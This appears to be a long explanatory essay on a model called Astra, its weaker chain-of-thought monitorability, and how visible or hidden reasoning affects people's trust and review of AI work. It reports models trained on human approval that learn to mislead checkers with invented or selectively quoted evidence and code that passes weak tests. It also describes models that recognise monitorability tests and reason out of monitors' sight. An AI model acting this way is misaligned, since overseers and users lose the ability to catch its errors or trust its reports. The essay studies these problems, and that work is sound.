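OpenAI says Astra's alignment results make it confident about releasing the model despite the loss of monitorability. This reasoning is sound where the results rest on visible actions, but partly circular where they rest on an absence of suspicious reasoning, because that kind of evidence has become less reliable. OpenAI expects that if later models decline in the same way, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many forms of misbehaviour. The findings describe the model as released in September and may not hold for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

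### The dispute over recurrent depth

Shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, the design that repeats some layers before writing each token. Models with this design are also called looped transformers. For example, one with 40 layers might run 20 of them once and the other 20 three times. It would then do 80 layers' worth of computation per token while storing only 40.

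According to Fortune (2026), the method can considerably reduce the computing power needed to process a prompt, at a time when many businesses complain about the cost of frontier models. But it also means that part of the reasoning is no longer in natural language. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exist in the AI industry" (quoted in the explainer *What Is a Looped Transformer?*).

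OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the reporting was confused. He said the computational depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth here is roughly the opaque serial depth that Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured. If Pachocki is right, the loops have not made Astra's hidden sequence of steps vastly longer than GPT-4's was in 2023.

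*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that Astra, unlike older recurrent networks, does not carry a hidden state that keeps growing over a whole task, and that extra loops on one token presumably stop being useful at some point. OpenAI has probably kept the number of loops below that limit. But the design is a step towards models that do more of their reasoning out of sight, and later models could go further.

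The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka doubts that looping is especially to blame, because repeated layers add computation before the next token just as ordinary layers do, and they don't stop a model from writing out its reasoning. A looped model may need fewer written steps, but a larger model without loops may too. This agrees with OpenAI's earlier finding that large models tend to be harder to monitor than smaller ones of equal ability.

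Forkast attributes the problems with Astra's reasoning to recurrent depth, but OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause one of them, the model's increased control over its chain of thought. Unlike in previous models, this control increased especially during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the chain of thought directly. It has not found the cause, but it has found that the increase goes together with Astra's greater ability to work without a chain of thought. Extra depth could plausibly have improved that ability, so the architecture may have contributed to part of the problem even if it did not cause the change in control.

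Depth also seems to be an incomplete measure of what a model can do without written reasoning. Astra's depth is at most about twice GPT-4's, but its time horizon without written reasoning may be ten times that of earlier models. These two ratios have different baselines, so they are not directly comparable. Still, a better-trained network can do more with the same depth. It may have memorised more intermediate results, or found ways to do more work in parallel, as Haiku did with its two paths for addition.

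Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gave three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring chains of thought:

- **Reasoning mixes with communication.** Models now reason while talking to people, working with other AI systems and using tools. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which makes it harder to keep the chain of thought free from the pressure of training.
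- **Models can manage their own reasoning.** They are getting better at thinking about their reasoning process and manipulating it.
- **Models need to write less.** Improvements in pre-training have made them much more capable without any written reasoning.

Recurrent depth is not on the list, although it could add to the last problem. The first reason also threatens the policy that has helped keep chains of thought informative. OpenAI rewards the outcome of the reasoning and tries not to reward or penalize the reasoning itself, so a model gains nothing directly by hiding a bad intention there. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, partly to avoid pressure to make it presentable. The policy is hard to maintain when a message to another agent is both part of the reasoning and something developers need to check.

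### Whether readable reasoning can last

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by researchers from competing AI companies, independent institutes and universities, had anticipated this kind of trouble. Its subtitle called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The researchers thought it fragile because more reinforcement learning, direct pressure on the chain of thought or new architectures that reason internally could each remove it. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

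Astra is an early test of that advice. OpenAI measured the decline and published it, which is much of what the paper had asked for. Publishing it did not prevent the decline, and OpenAI still released the model. The paper had not set a level below which a developer should stop.

There is a strong case that chains of thought were never going to be a lasting safeguard. More capable models need to write out less of their reasoning, and developers who want cheaper and faster answers have a reason to encourage this. If Raschka is right that larger models have much the same effect as loops, banning recurrent depth would only slow the decline in written reasoning. On this view, developers should use the extra time to build other methods of oversight, and treat any safety plan that depends on reading a model's chain of thought as temporary.

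However, the evidence that monitorability will inevitably decline is incomplete. OpenAI's two training runs in 2025 showed no decline, and its experiments with smaller models suggest that developers can recover some monitorability by having models reason for longer. Pachocki does not consider the problems insurmountable. He hopes that a better understanding of how training goals interact will make chains of thought more informative again, and that monitors with direct access to a network's internal activity can supplement them. He still expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit how fast AI can progress.

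Pachocki also argues that companies should not set the limits alone. He wants commitments like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, to become widely mandated safety standards for further development. Outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce them. Until such standards exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, because he believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

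To apply a shared limit on opaque reasoning, an auditor would probably need both a cap on a model's depth and a minimum score on monitorability tests. The auditor could calculate depth if given access to the model's design, and Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is already close to a statement of depth. But a cap alone would probably have allowed Astra, whose depth had grown little while its monitorability fell. A minimum test score would address the problem more directly, but it would depend on the chosen monitor and behaviours, and a model that recognised the tests could pass them without being easy to monitor elsewhere.

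Either kind of limit would have drawbacks. A developer that used a smaller model with longer reasoning would need extra computing power, which OpenAI calls the "monitorability tax", and its customers might wait longer for answers. A company that did this alone would be at a disadvantage against its competitors, which is a practical reason for companies to share the limit.

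## How explanations affect users' trust

Someone who asks an AI model a question must usually decide whether to act on the answer without a monitor to consult. The answer often comes with an explanation, which may help them tell good answers from bad ones or may simply make every answer more convincing.

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, whereas trustworthiness is how much the system deserves that trust for a given task. Because people can trust a poor system or distrust a good one, researchers mostly measure reliance, which is what people do with the output. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines over-reliance as accepting a wrong output and under-reliance as failing to accept a correct one. *Enhancing Understanding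 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and users accept 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The table compares two explanations that the developer might add.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
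|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation: users accept 80% of all answers | 720 | 80 | 90% |
| Persuasive explanation: users accept 95% of all answers | 855 | 95 | 90% |
| Informative explanation: users accept 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones | 855 | 40 | about 95.5% |

The persuasive explanation leads users to accept 135 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones. This helps overall as long as a wrong answer does less than nine times as much harm as a right one does good. But users are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and an accepted answer is no more likely to be right than before.

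Counting acceptances this way means judging each decision by its result. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that someone who consults the best doctor in the world and has an unlucky outcome did not make a bad choice. They prefer to call reliance appropriate if a person accepts the AI's advice whenever the AI is likely to do better than that person would. For example, someone who is right 60% of the time and is unsure of an answer should take advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even though the advice will occasionally be wrong. This is a better rule for users, who cannot know the result in advance, but researchers still need to count results to find out whether an explanation is informative or only persuasive.

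### Persuasion without better judgement

In early experiments, people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its advice, but this may not have been because they understood the advice better. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI was usually much more accurate than the people, so anyone who followed it more closely would have done better, with or without understanding it. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI's help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%.

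Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the AI.

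On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's top choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes themselves.

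A language model can also learn to argue for its answers, and developers often train it on human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects people's judgement. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. The researchers rewarded both models using imitations of human judgements. A program had to pass only the two simplest tests to earn the reward, because people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests.

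Training made people approve the models' work more often but made the work barely more correct. Among passage questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. People had three minutes to check each passage question and ten to check each program, and they put in at least as much effort after training as before.

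Wen and colleagues also examined how the wrong answers had become more convincing. The question-answering model made more consistent arguments from evidence it had invented or quoted selectively. The programs were harder to read, so checkers had to rely on their own tests, all of which a faulty program could pass. When the researchers instead trained models on actual correctness, they gave more right answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. All of these models were small by current standards, so the size of the effect may differ today. But any reward that depends on a hurried check can favour work that passes without being right.

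A longer explanation can make people more confident in a model's answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the probability that a model's answer was right. In one experiment, some responses contained only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", while others added a short or long explanation. People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none.

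The extra text did not improve participants' judgement. When a right answer and a wrong answer were paired at random, participants had given the right one the higher probability an average of 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the single sentence. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference between the two explanation types could easily be chance.

### Showing people the model's reasoning

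A chain of thought might be less persuasive than a finished argument, since it can contain doubts and abandoned attempts. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared the two in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high school graduates problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, so that participants would know enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones from DeepSeek's R1, and earned a bonus for judging correctly. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

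| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the chain of thought accepted a larger share of right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. These results are more favourable to chains of thought than the paper's conclusion, which is that they persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The one-sided argument came closer to pure persuasion, since it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. People accepted the smallest share of wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, but each percentage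 rests on about a hundred judgements, so a difference of seven points could be chance.

Participants also said that 56.5% of the chains of thought and 83.0% of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those arguments after R1 had finished. A user's feeling of understanding is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful.

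*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) found a clearer cost in a larger experiment, in which 752 people acted as hiring managers. In the first 20 cases, both the participants and the AI had a candidate's scores for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. Participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again.

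In the second set of cases, participants who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time. Agreement rose to 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning, although neither could take personality fit into account. The extra score improved accuracy by 18.2% without reasoning, but only 16.2% with brief reasoning and 15.0% with extensive reasoning. Part of this gap may reflect a better starting point, since seeing the reasoning had modestly helped people in the first 20 cases, but that would less easily explain the rise in agreement.

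Unlike Steyvers and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that the length of an explanation made no difference. Their short version already contained one complete line of reasoning for the recommendation, which may have been enough to persuade people. Shortening an explanation may therefore not prevent over-reliance if it still makes a convincing argument.

Readers also notice some types of error more often than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture and a model's reasoning about whether someone's conduct was acceptable. The researchers had planted errors in some of the chains of reasoning. Readers reported an error in 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the chains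 that had none.

Omissions barely reduced readers' agreement with the model's verdict, from 4.21 to 4.00 on a seven-point scale. Yet omission was the most common error when Park and colleagues examined ordinary reasoning from six models. An unfaithful chain of thought that leaves out an influential hint has the same kind of fault. Park's readers could compare the reasoning with the scenario, but a user who does not know about the hint cannot tell from the chain of thought that it is missing.

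People do not necessarily prefer the format that helps them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with errors planted in some of it. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats led them to flag more correct reasoning as wrong, and to trust the reasoning highly while being little inclined to check it.

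In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without explanations from a language model. Explanations improved their accuracy by about 29% and their confidence by about 25%. The study is small, and volunteers would also have become more accurate by simply following a model that was usually right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The explanations did not meaningfully improve average accuracy, and they slowed decisions.

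### Whether explanations help by making checking easier

Fok and Weld propose that these results are mixed because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. Suppose an AI claims there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. For many hard problems in computing, too, finding a solution may take a very long time but checking a proposed one is quick.

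The same style of explanation can pass this test for one question and fail it for another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm the answer. If someone asks whether a film review is positive, highlighted praise is not enough, because the reviewer may condemn the film later. Even the maze route has limits, because a route that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no solution, and a valid route does not prove that it is the shortest.

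On this theory, whether an explanation is faithful matters little for a single decision. An AI could find the route by one method and justify it by another, and the person could still check the route drawn on the page. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations have other uses, such as finding faults in a system or learning over time what it can do.

Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five cases where they judged that the explanations allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, people working with the AI did as well without the explanation. The pattern suggests that explanations help when they allow verification, but Fok and Weld decided which ones did so when the results were already known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

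Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a similar idea in five maze experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI recommended the right one 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its route passed through a wall. The researchers expected people to accept the recommendation unchecked when the effort of checking outweighed the benefit of being right.

Highlighting the AI's suggested route reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but not in easy or medium ones. Writing out the route as "left, up, right" did not help, because following the words through the maze took too much effort. In an exploratory test with 15 people, over-reliance fell to zero when the highlighted line turned blue after crossing a wall. People also checked more carefully when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

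This is good evidence that over-reliance can be avoided, but mazes are an unusually favourable case because every wrong answer came with a visible error. Wen and colleagues found that training can remove the errors people usually look for. A chain of thought may also be more like the written directions than the coloured line.

Evidence on explanations from language models is mixed. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources, which give people something to check, increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Noticing inconsistencies in an explanation also reduced over-reliance. But in *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that linked a model's claims about research papers to the evidence lowered people's stated trust without significantly changing how much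 they relied on the model. Some participants had little time to edit the answers, so checking may still have taken too long.

Palod and colleagues' results also count against a strict version of the theory. Participants who said they could not solve a problem judged 46.7% of answers correctly without an explanation and 58.9% with a chain of thought. Perhaps they could check some steps of a solution they could not have produced. An explanation may also give useful signs of quality, such as hesitation or confusion, without allowing a proper check.

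Advice can also be useful without an explanation. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people working with an AI that was right 58% of the time were more accurate than the AI and more accurate than they had been before seeing its advice. This was true in every group, including the one that saw no explanation. The evidence therefore best supports a limited version of Fok and Weld's claim, that making errors easier to find often helps, provided people have the time and motivation to look.

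### Confidence in place of an explanation

If a user cannot check an answer, it may help to know how likely the answer is to be right. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match its record, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Steyvers and colleagues measured the mismatch by sorting answers into bands of similar confidence:

expected calibration error = the sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share right|

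For example, suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and is right on 80% of them. It gives the other half with 60% confidence and is right on 60% of them. The error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, or five percentage points.

A model can be well calibrated without helping users decide which answers to accept. In the earlier example, the model could attach 90% confidence to each of its 1,000 answers and be perfectly calibrated, but users would not know which 100 were wrong. If it instead gave 800 answers with 98% confidence and 200 with 58%, and was right on 784 and 116 of them respectively, it would still be perfectly calibrated. Users who accepted only the first group would then get 784 right answers and 16 wrong ones, but they would have to check or discard the other 200, most of which are right.

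Models often have useful information about whether their answers are right that their explanations do not convey. Steyvers and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o assigned internally to possible answers. This confidence was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. For people who read the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was only about 59% to 60%.

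The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" for a doubtful answer, "I am somewhat sure" for a middling one and "I am sure" for a likely one. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. With only a few words, this wording achieved more than most of the explanations in these experiments.

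However, participants' own answers did not become more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know enough to correct it. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. A confidence statement is most useful to someone who can act on doubt, such as by consulting an expert or running a test.

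A model's stated confidence has to match its actual chance of being right. Steyvers and colleagues note that stated confidence tends to be less accurate than the model's internal probabilities, which users normally cannot see. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their AI's confidence scores before showing them to people. When Park and colleagues added words such as "definitely" regardless of whether the reasoning was sound, readers detected fewer errors, although their stated trust did not change.

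Even an accurate confidence score reflects only the information available to the model. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell which answers were right among those with the same score. Telling them apart requires information that the score does not reflect. A hiring manager who has a candidate's personality score has such information, but a recommendation marked "80% confident" would not show how to combine it with that information.

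### When people reject good answers

Researchers disagree about whether people more often trust AI too much or too little. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe over-reliance as the most frequent error in experiments, while *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues that found under-reliance to be more common. Part of the disagreement may come from whether researchers compare error rates or total errors. In the example without an explanation, users accept 80 of 100 wrong answers (80%) and reject 180 of 900 right ones (20%). Over-reliance has the higher rate, but under-reliance causes more mistakes. As models become more accurate, a growing share of users' mistakes could be rejections of right answers.

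An explanation that people cannot follow may add to these rejections. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study accepted only 35.6% of the answers when they found the chain of thought unhelpful. Their suspicion was partly justified, because most of those answers were wrong. But training for correct answers can improve a model's answers while making its writing harder to follow. Users who treat confusing text as a sign of error would then reject good work. For example, a programmer might reject a correct code change because the agent described it in Claudish.

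Measures against over-reliance can also make under-reliance worse. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with measures that made people think before seeing the AI's explanation, for instance by imposing a delay. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer right ones, and they performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. A general warning to be careful could have the same effect. For example, if 900 of 1,000 answers were right and a warning lowered acceptance from 80% to 60% for right and wrong answers alike, users would reject 20 more wrong answers and 180 more right ones.

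## What opaque work costs the people who use it

How long it takes to check an AI model's work depends partly on what the model's provider lets people see. People who use the leading commercial models see at most a summary of the raw chain of thought, so when an answer looks odd, they cannot read the model's working to find out why.

### Why companies hide the chain of thought

OpenAI began hiding its models' reasoning text in September 2024 with o1-preview, partly to avoid pressure to train the text to look presentable, which would have made it less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the model, adds that the company did not want to show users unaligned reasoning. Hiding the text met both aims but left users unable to read it.

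The announcement also listed user experience and competitive advantage among the reasons, without ranking them. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, objected to the decision and took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training their models on OpenAI's reasoning, a practice called distillation. Two years later, Pachocki confirmed that preventing distillation had been a reason, but said it was secondary to keeping the chain of thought monitorable. Outsiders cannot easily test that ranking, because both aims led to the same product.

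Companies are technically able to show the text. OpenAI also publishes the gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run. Its guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks developers who host these models to return the raw reasoning by default, and adds that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for now.

### What customers get instead

Anthropic used to show customers more of its models' reasoning. According to its guide *Extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models that followed returned summaries, and customers who needed the full text had to contact the sales team. According to the company's current guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text. The table compares this with the practices described in two other guides for developers, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking*.

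| Company and models | What developers get by default | What they can request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | The answer | A summary, with a level of detail that depends on the model |
| Anthropic, Claude 5 and later | The answer and an empty space for the reasoning | A summary written by a different model, or short progress updates (in testing) |
| Google, Gemini 3 | The answer | A summary, which may be empty for simple requests |

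All three companies charge for the full hidden text. In one example in OpenAI's guide, the customer pays for 1,186 tokens but can read only about 14% of them, because the other 1,024 are reasoning. The companies can also send developers an encrypted copy of the reasoning. Developers cannot read it, but they pass it back so that the model can continue its work. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in their answers when asked.

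What people see of a model's reasoning also varies between products from the same company. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum in the summer of 2026, a user gave the same model the same puzzle through the company's coding agent, Codex, and through its paid service for developers. The puzzle was to find one counterfeit coin among twelve in three weighings. Codex returned only headings, such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle". The paid service returned whole paragraphs, but the one the user posted was about how to word the answer clearly and would not have helped anyone check that the weighings worked.

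### What a summary is good for

A summary can show that a model has misunderstood a request. If someone asks for a report on a company's costs and the summary describes plans to analyse its prices, the user can stop the model and correct it. Google recommends reading summaries to understand failures and improve prompts.

Finding a smaller mistake may require the full text of the model's reasoning. When Google replaced raw reasoning with summaries in AI Studio, its developer tool, many developers complained in a forum thread titled *Massive Regression*. One had used the raw text to catch wrong assumptions, and had also found flaws in their own material described there but left out of the final answer. Google acknowledged in the thread that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug prompts and check the model's assumptions.

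Losing access to Gemini's raw thoughts matters less to consumers than to developers. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying that very few people read them in the consumer app. A Google post in the thread suggested that raw thoughts might one day become a critical requirement for all AI systems, as models do more of their work while reasoning.

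The summaries' accuracy is unclear. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, while another user in the thread claimed that Google's were often plain wrong because a smaller model misread the main model's reasoning. Neither gives measurements. Even an accurate summary can leave out doubts and abandoned attempts.

A summary is also a poor basis for an audit. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna (2026) looked through the session records that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his computer. He expected to find the model's reasoning but found a 600-character encrypted signature and no text. He warns people to consider this before they promise anyone an audit trail. They can keep a record of the instructions, the agent's actions and the results, which is often enough to establish what the agent did. That record is much weaker evidence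 of why the agent did it, although the raw chain of thought would not settle that question either, since it can be unfaithful.

### When checking costs more than the work

Opaque work can take so long to check that using AI no longer saves time. A simple model of the expected cost of one task shows how:

expected cost = checking time + *p*·*d*·*r* + *p*·(1 − *d*)·*L*

Here *p* is the probability that the AI's work contains an error, and *d* is the share of errors that the check catches. If the check catches an error, the person redoes the task, which takes time *r*. If it misses one, the person suffers a loss *L*, such as the time needed to repair the damage.

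Suppose, for illustration, that the AI makes an error in 5% of tasks, a check catches 90% of errors, and each task takes 60 minutes by hand. A check takes 25 minutes if the work is readable and 50 minutes if it is opaque. Redoing the work when a check catches an error takes an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × 60 = 2.7 minutes per task. If each missed error loses the user *L* minutes, the average loss per task is 0.05 × 0.1 × *L*, which is 3 minutes if *L* is 600 and 30 minutes if *L* is 6,000.

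| Approach | Expected cost if a missed error costs 600 minutes | Expected cost if a missed error costs 6,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Use the AI's work without checking | 30 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Check readable work | 30.7 minutes | 57.7 minutes |
| Check opaque work | 55.7 minutes | 82.7 minutes |
| Do the task by hand, without errors | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

With the smaller loss, skipping the check is tempting because it takes slightly less time overall than checking readable work and much less than checking opaque work. A check is worthwhile only if it takes less time than *p*·*d*·(*L* − *r*), which is 24.3 minutes here.

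With the larger loss, that limit rises to about 267 minutes, so even a slow check is far better than none. But checking opaque work now takes longer than doing the task by hand. Handing the task to the AI is worthwhile only if the work will be readable, and even then it saves just over two minutes.

More accurate models would reduce the expected time lost to errors and checking, but opaque work would still take 25 minutes longer to check than readable work. If the error rate fell to 1% and the larger loss stayed the same, the expected time lost would be 31.5 minutes for readable work, 56.5 minutes for opaque work and 60 minutes with no check. Checking would account for nearly all of the time lost on work that was checked.

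In the model, people are also assumed to spend as long checking opaque work as it requires, but the maze experiments on over-reliance suggest that they often check less when checking is harder. If they spent only 25 minutes and caught half of the errors, the expected total time with the larger loss would be 176.5 minutes, more than twice that of a full check. The person who saves time by skipping a check may also not be the one who suffers the loss. If a programmer approves faulty code, colleagues or customers may be harmed.

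### Programmers produce more than they can review

Programmers have had to decide, on a large scale, how much to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month before the announcement and 44.3 by April 2026.

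The company's number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also wrote less in the reviews they did. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

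Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Any missed errors may have been rare or minor, or may not have appeared yet. He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but their measures could not detect most defects, service failures or code that will be hard to maintain.

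Public code from AI developers shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and typically 8.1 percentage points fewer of those that did. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% before agents came into use to below 30%. Their work was therefore already reviewed less than other people's before they used agents.

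Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code reaches users. They matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier. AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of software releases by only 30%. The number of new apps grew in most of the app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps did not grow in any of them.

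Comparing 180% with 30% slightly overstates the gap. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, because these agents cannot release software themselves. Without them, commits still rose by about 140%, far more than releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula shows what this implies. If the amount of code *C* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and have equal weight, then

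output = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by only 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption, but the limit explains why writing code faster can have so little effect on what a company releases.

Neither study shows that opacity caused these bottlenecks, because neither measured how readable the AI's work was. Twice as many pull requests would take twice as long to read even if they were all perfectly clear. One result from He and colleagues hints that opacity may contribute. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than other changes of similar size, and attracted 9% more comments, but did not go through more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have found them harder to understand. They may also have been busier, which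 is how He and colleagues interpret the delay, or the changes may have been more complex in ways the study did not measure. A direct test would give reviewers the same code with either a clear or an obscure explanation and compare how long they took and how many errors they found.

### Debugging, handover and maintenance

The cost model covers one check by one person, but software may be used for years, and other people have to repair and change it. If five of them each need an extra 25 minutes to understand an opaque piece of code, they spend an extra 125 minutes in total, more than twice as long as writing it by hand would have taken. Skipping the first review can add to this time, because reviews spread knowledge of the code as well as catching defects. If no person reads a change when the agent makes it, the first one to study it may be someone trying to fix a fault.

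Suppose an agent makes a program wait two seconds before saving a file. A year later, someone trying to speed up the program needs to know whether the delay is a mistake or prevents a problem elsewhere. A human author might remember, but the agent's reasoning is probably gone, because in the multi-step conversations that OpenAI's guide describes, the system carries the visible text forward and discards the reasoning. If someone asks the agent about the delay, it can only write a new explanation, which may be wrong. The description attached to the change may not help much, since, as Normcore Tech complains, people who generate these descriptions often do not read them, so others see no reason to.

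Hidden reasoning can also make it harder to find faults in the AI service itself. In early 2026, users reported that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic investigated for about a month, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the problem to three separate changes. One changed how much the model reasoned by default, one dropped its earlier reasoning, and one was meant to make it less wordy. All three could look like worse answers, and users would have had trouble telling them apart without the raw reasoning.

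The research on maintenance is mixed. He and colleagues cite work that found AI assistance weakens developers' understanding of their code and their sense of responsibility for it. They also cite a controlled experiment in which code written with AI help was no harder for other developers to extend. But people helped write that code, so the result may not apply to changes an agent made alone and nobody read.

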